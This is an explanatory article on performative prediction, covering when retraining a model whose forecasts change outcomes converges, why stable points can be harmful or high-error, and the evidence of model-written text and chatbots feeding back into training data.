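For a simple example, let θ be the default rate a bank predicts, in per cent, and suppose the actual rate is 1 + 0.5θ, because higher predictions lead to higher interest rates. If the bank starts with a prediction of 0 and retrains after each round of loans, its predictions are

0 → 1 → 1.5 → 1.75 → 1.875 → … → 2

At θ = 2, the bank predicts 2% and 2% of borrowers default, so retraining changes nothing.

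Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The number ε measures how strongly the data reacts to a change in the model. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ around its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the model or the data changes. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1, and in the bank's case it is 0.5. If the actual rate were 1 + 1.5θ, the predictions would go from 0 to 1, 2.5 and 4.75, with each change larger than the last.

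Retraining can also alternate between predictions without ever settling. Suppose a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, so everyone takes it and it jams. The retrained app predicts a jam, so everyone avoids the road and it is clear again. As a partial solution, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes theoretical results showing that a random mixture of models can be stable however people react, even when no single model is.

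The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the theorem guarantees convergence only if all its assumptions hold. Large neural networks don't satisfy the curvature condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining a chatbot will converge.

### Why a stable point may be a bad one

The bank correctly predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, but half of those defaults happen only because of the prediction. If the bank had treated borrowers as though the risk were zero, 1% would have defaulted. The bank would never discover this from its records, because they always match its forecasts.

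A stable model may not even have the lowest prediction error. In a simplified version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, an event has a 70% chance of happening if the model predicts 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction above 50% raises the actual chance by 0.2 points.

| Model | Predicted chance | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
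| Lowest error | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The second model predicts too high because this makes the event more certain and therefore easier to predict. A company that minimises prediction error over the long run could have a reason to make its users more predictable, whether or not that is good for them.

Perdomo and colleagues show that stable models are close to lowest-error models when people react weakly and the loss is well-behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that with stronger reactions, the only stable point can have the highest error of all. This can happen when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where retraining still converges, and developers could easily take that convergence as a sign of success.

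### Evidence from models in use

The evidence is strongest for the spread of machine-written text. The survey by Visokay and colleagues leaves little doubt that developers who collect web pages also collect text written by models. Their figures don't show how much of that text passes developers' filters or how it affects the next model.

People also select and edit what models write. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that machine-written phrases become part of a community's language when people and institutions keep using them, and that later models then learn from that language. This could happen even if nobody posts raw model output. The argument is theoretical, and testing it would require distinguishing between phrases that people picked up from models and phrases that were becoming popular anyway.

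Zhang and Yu found that customers write less politely to chatbots than to human agents, which is moderate evidence that chatbots change the text companies collect. But they didn't follow the same customers over time, so their results don't establish whether using a chatbot changed how those customers wrote elsewhere.

Changes in preferences are harder to establish. Perdomo and colleagues mention recommendations that shape people's tastes, but they don't measure the effect. Suppose the shop's customers give long replies more thumbs-up in the assistant's second year than in its first. Customers may have come to like long replies, or those who disliked them may have stopped using the assistant. To find out, the shop could randomly assign customers to a brief or a wordy assistant for several months, then ask both groups, including anyone who stopped using it, to rate the same new replies.
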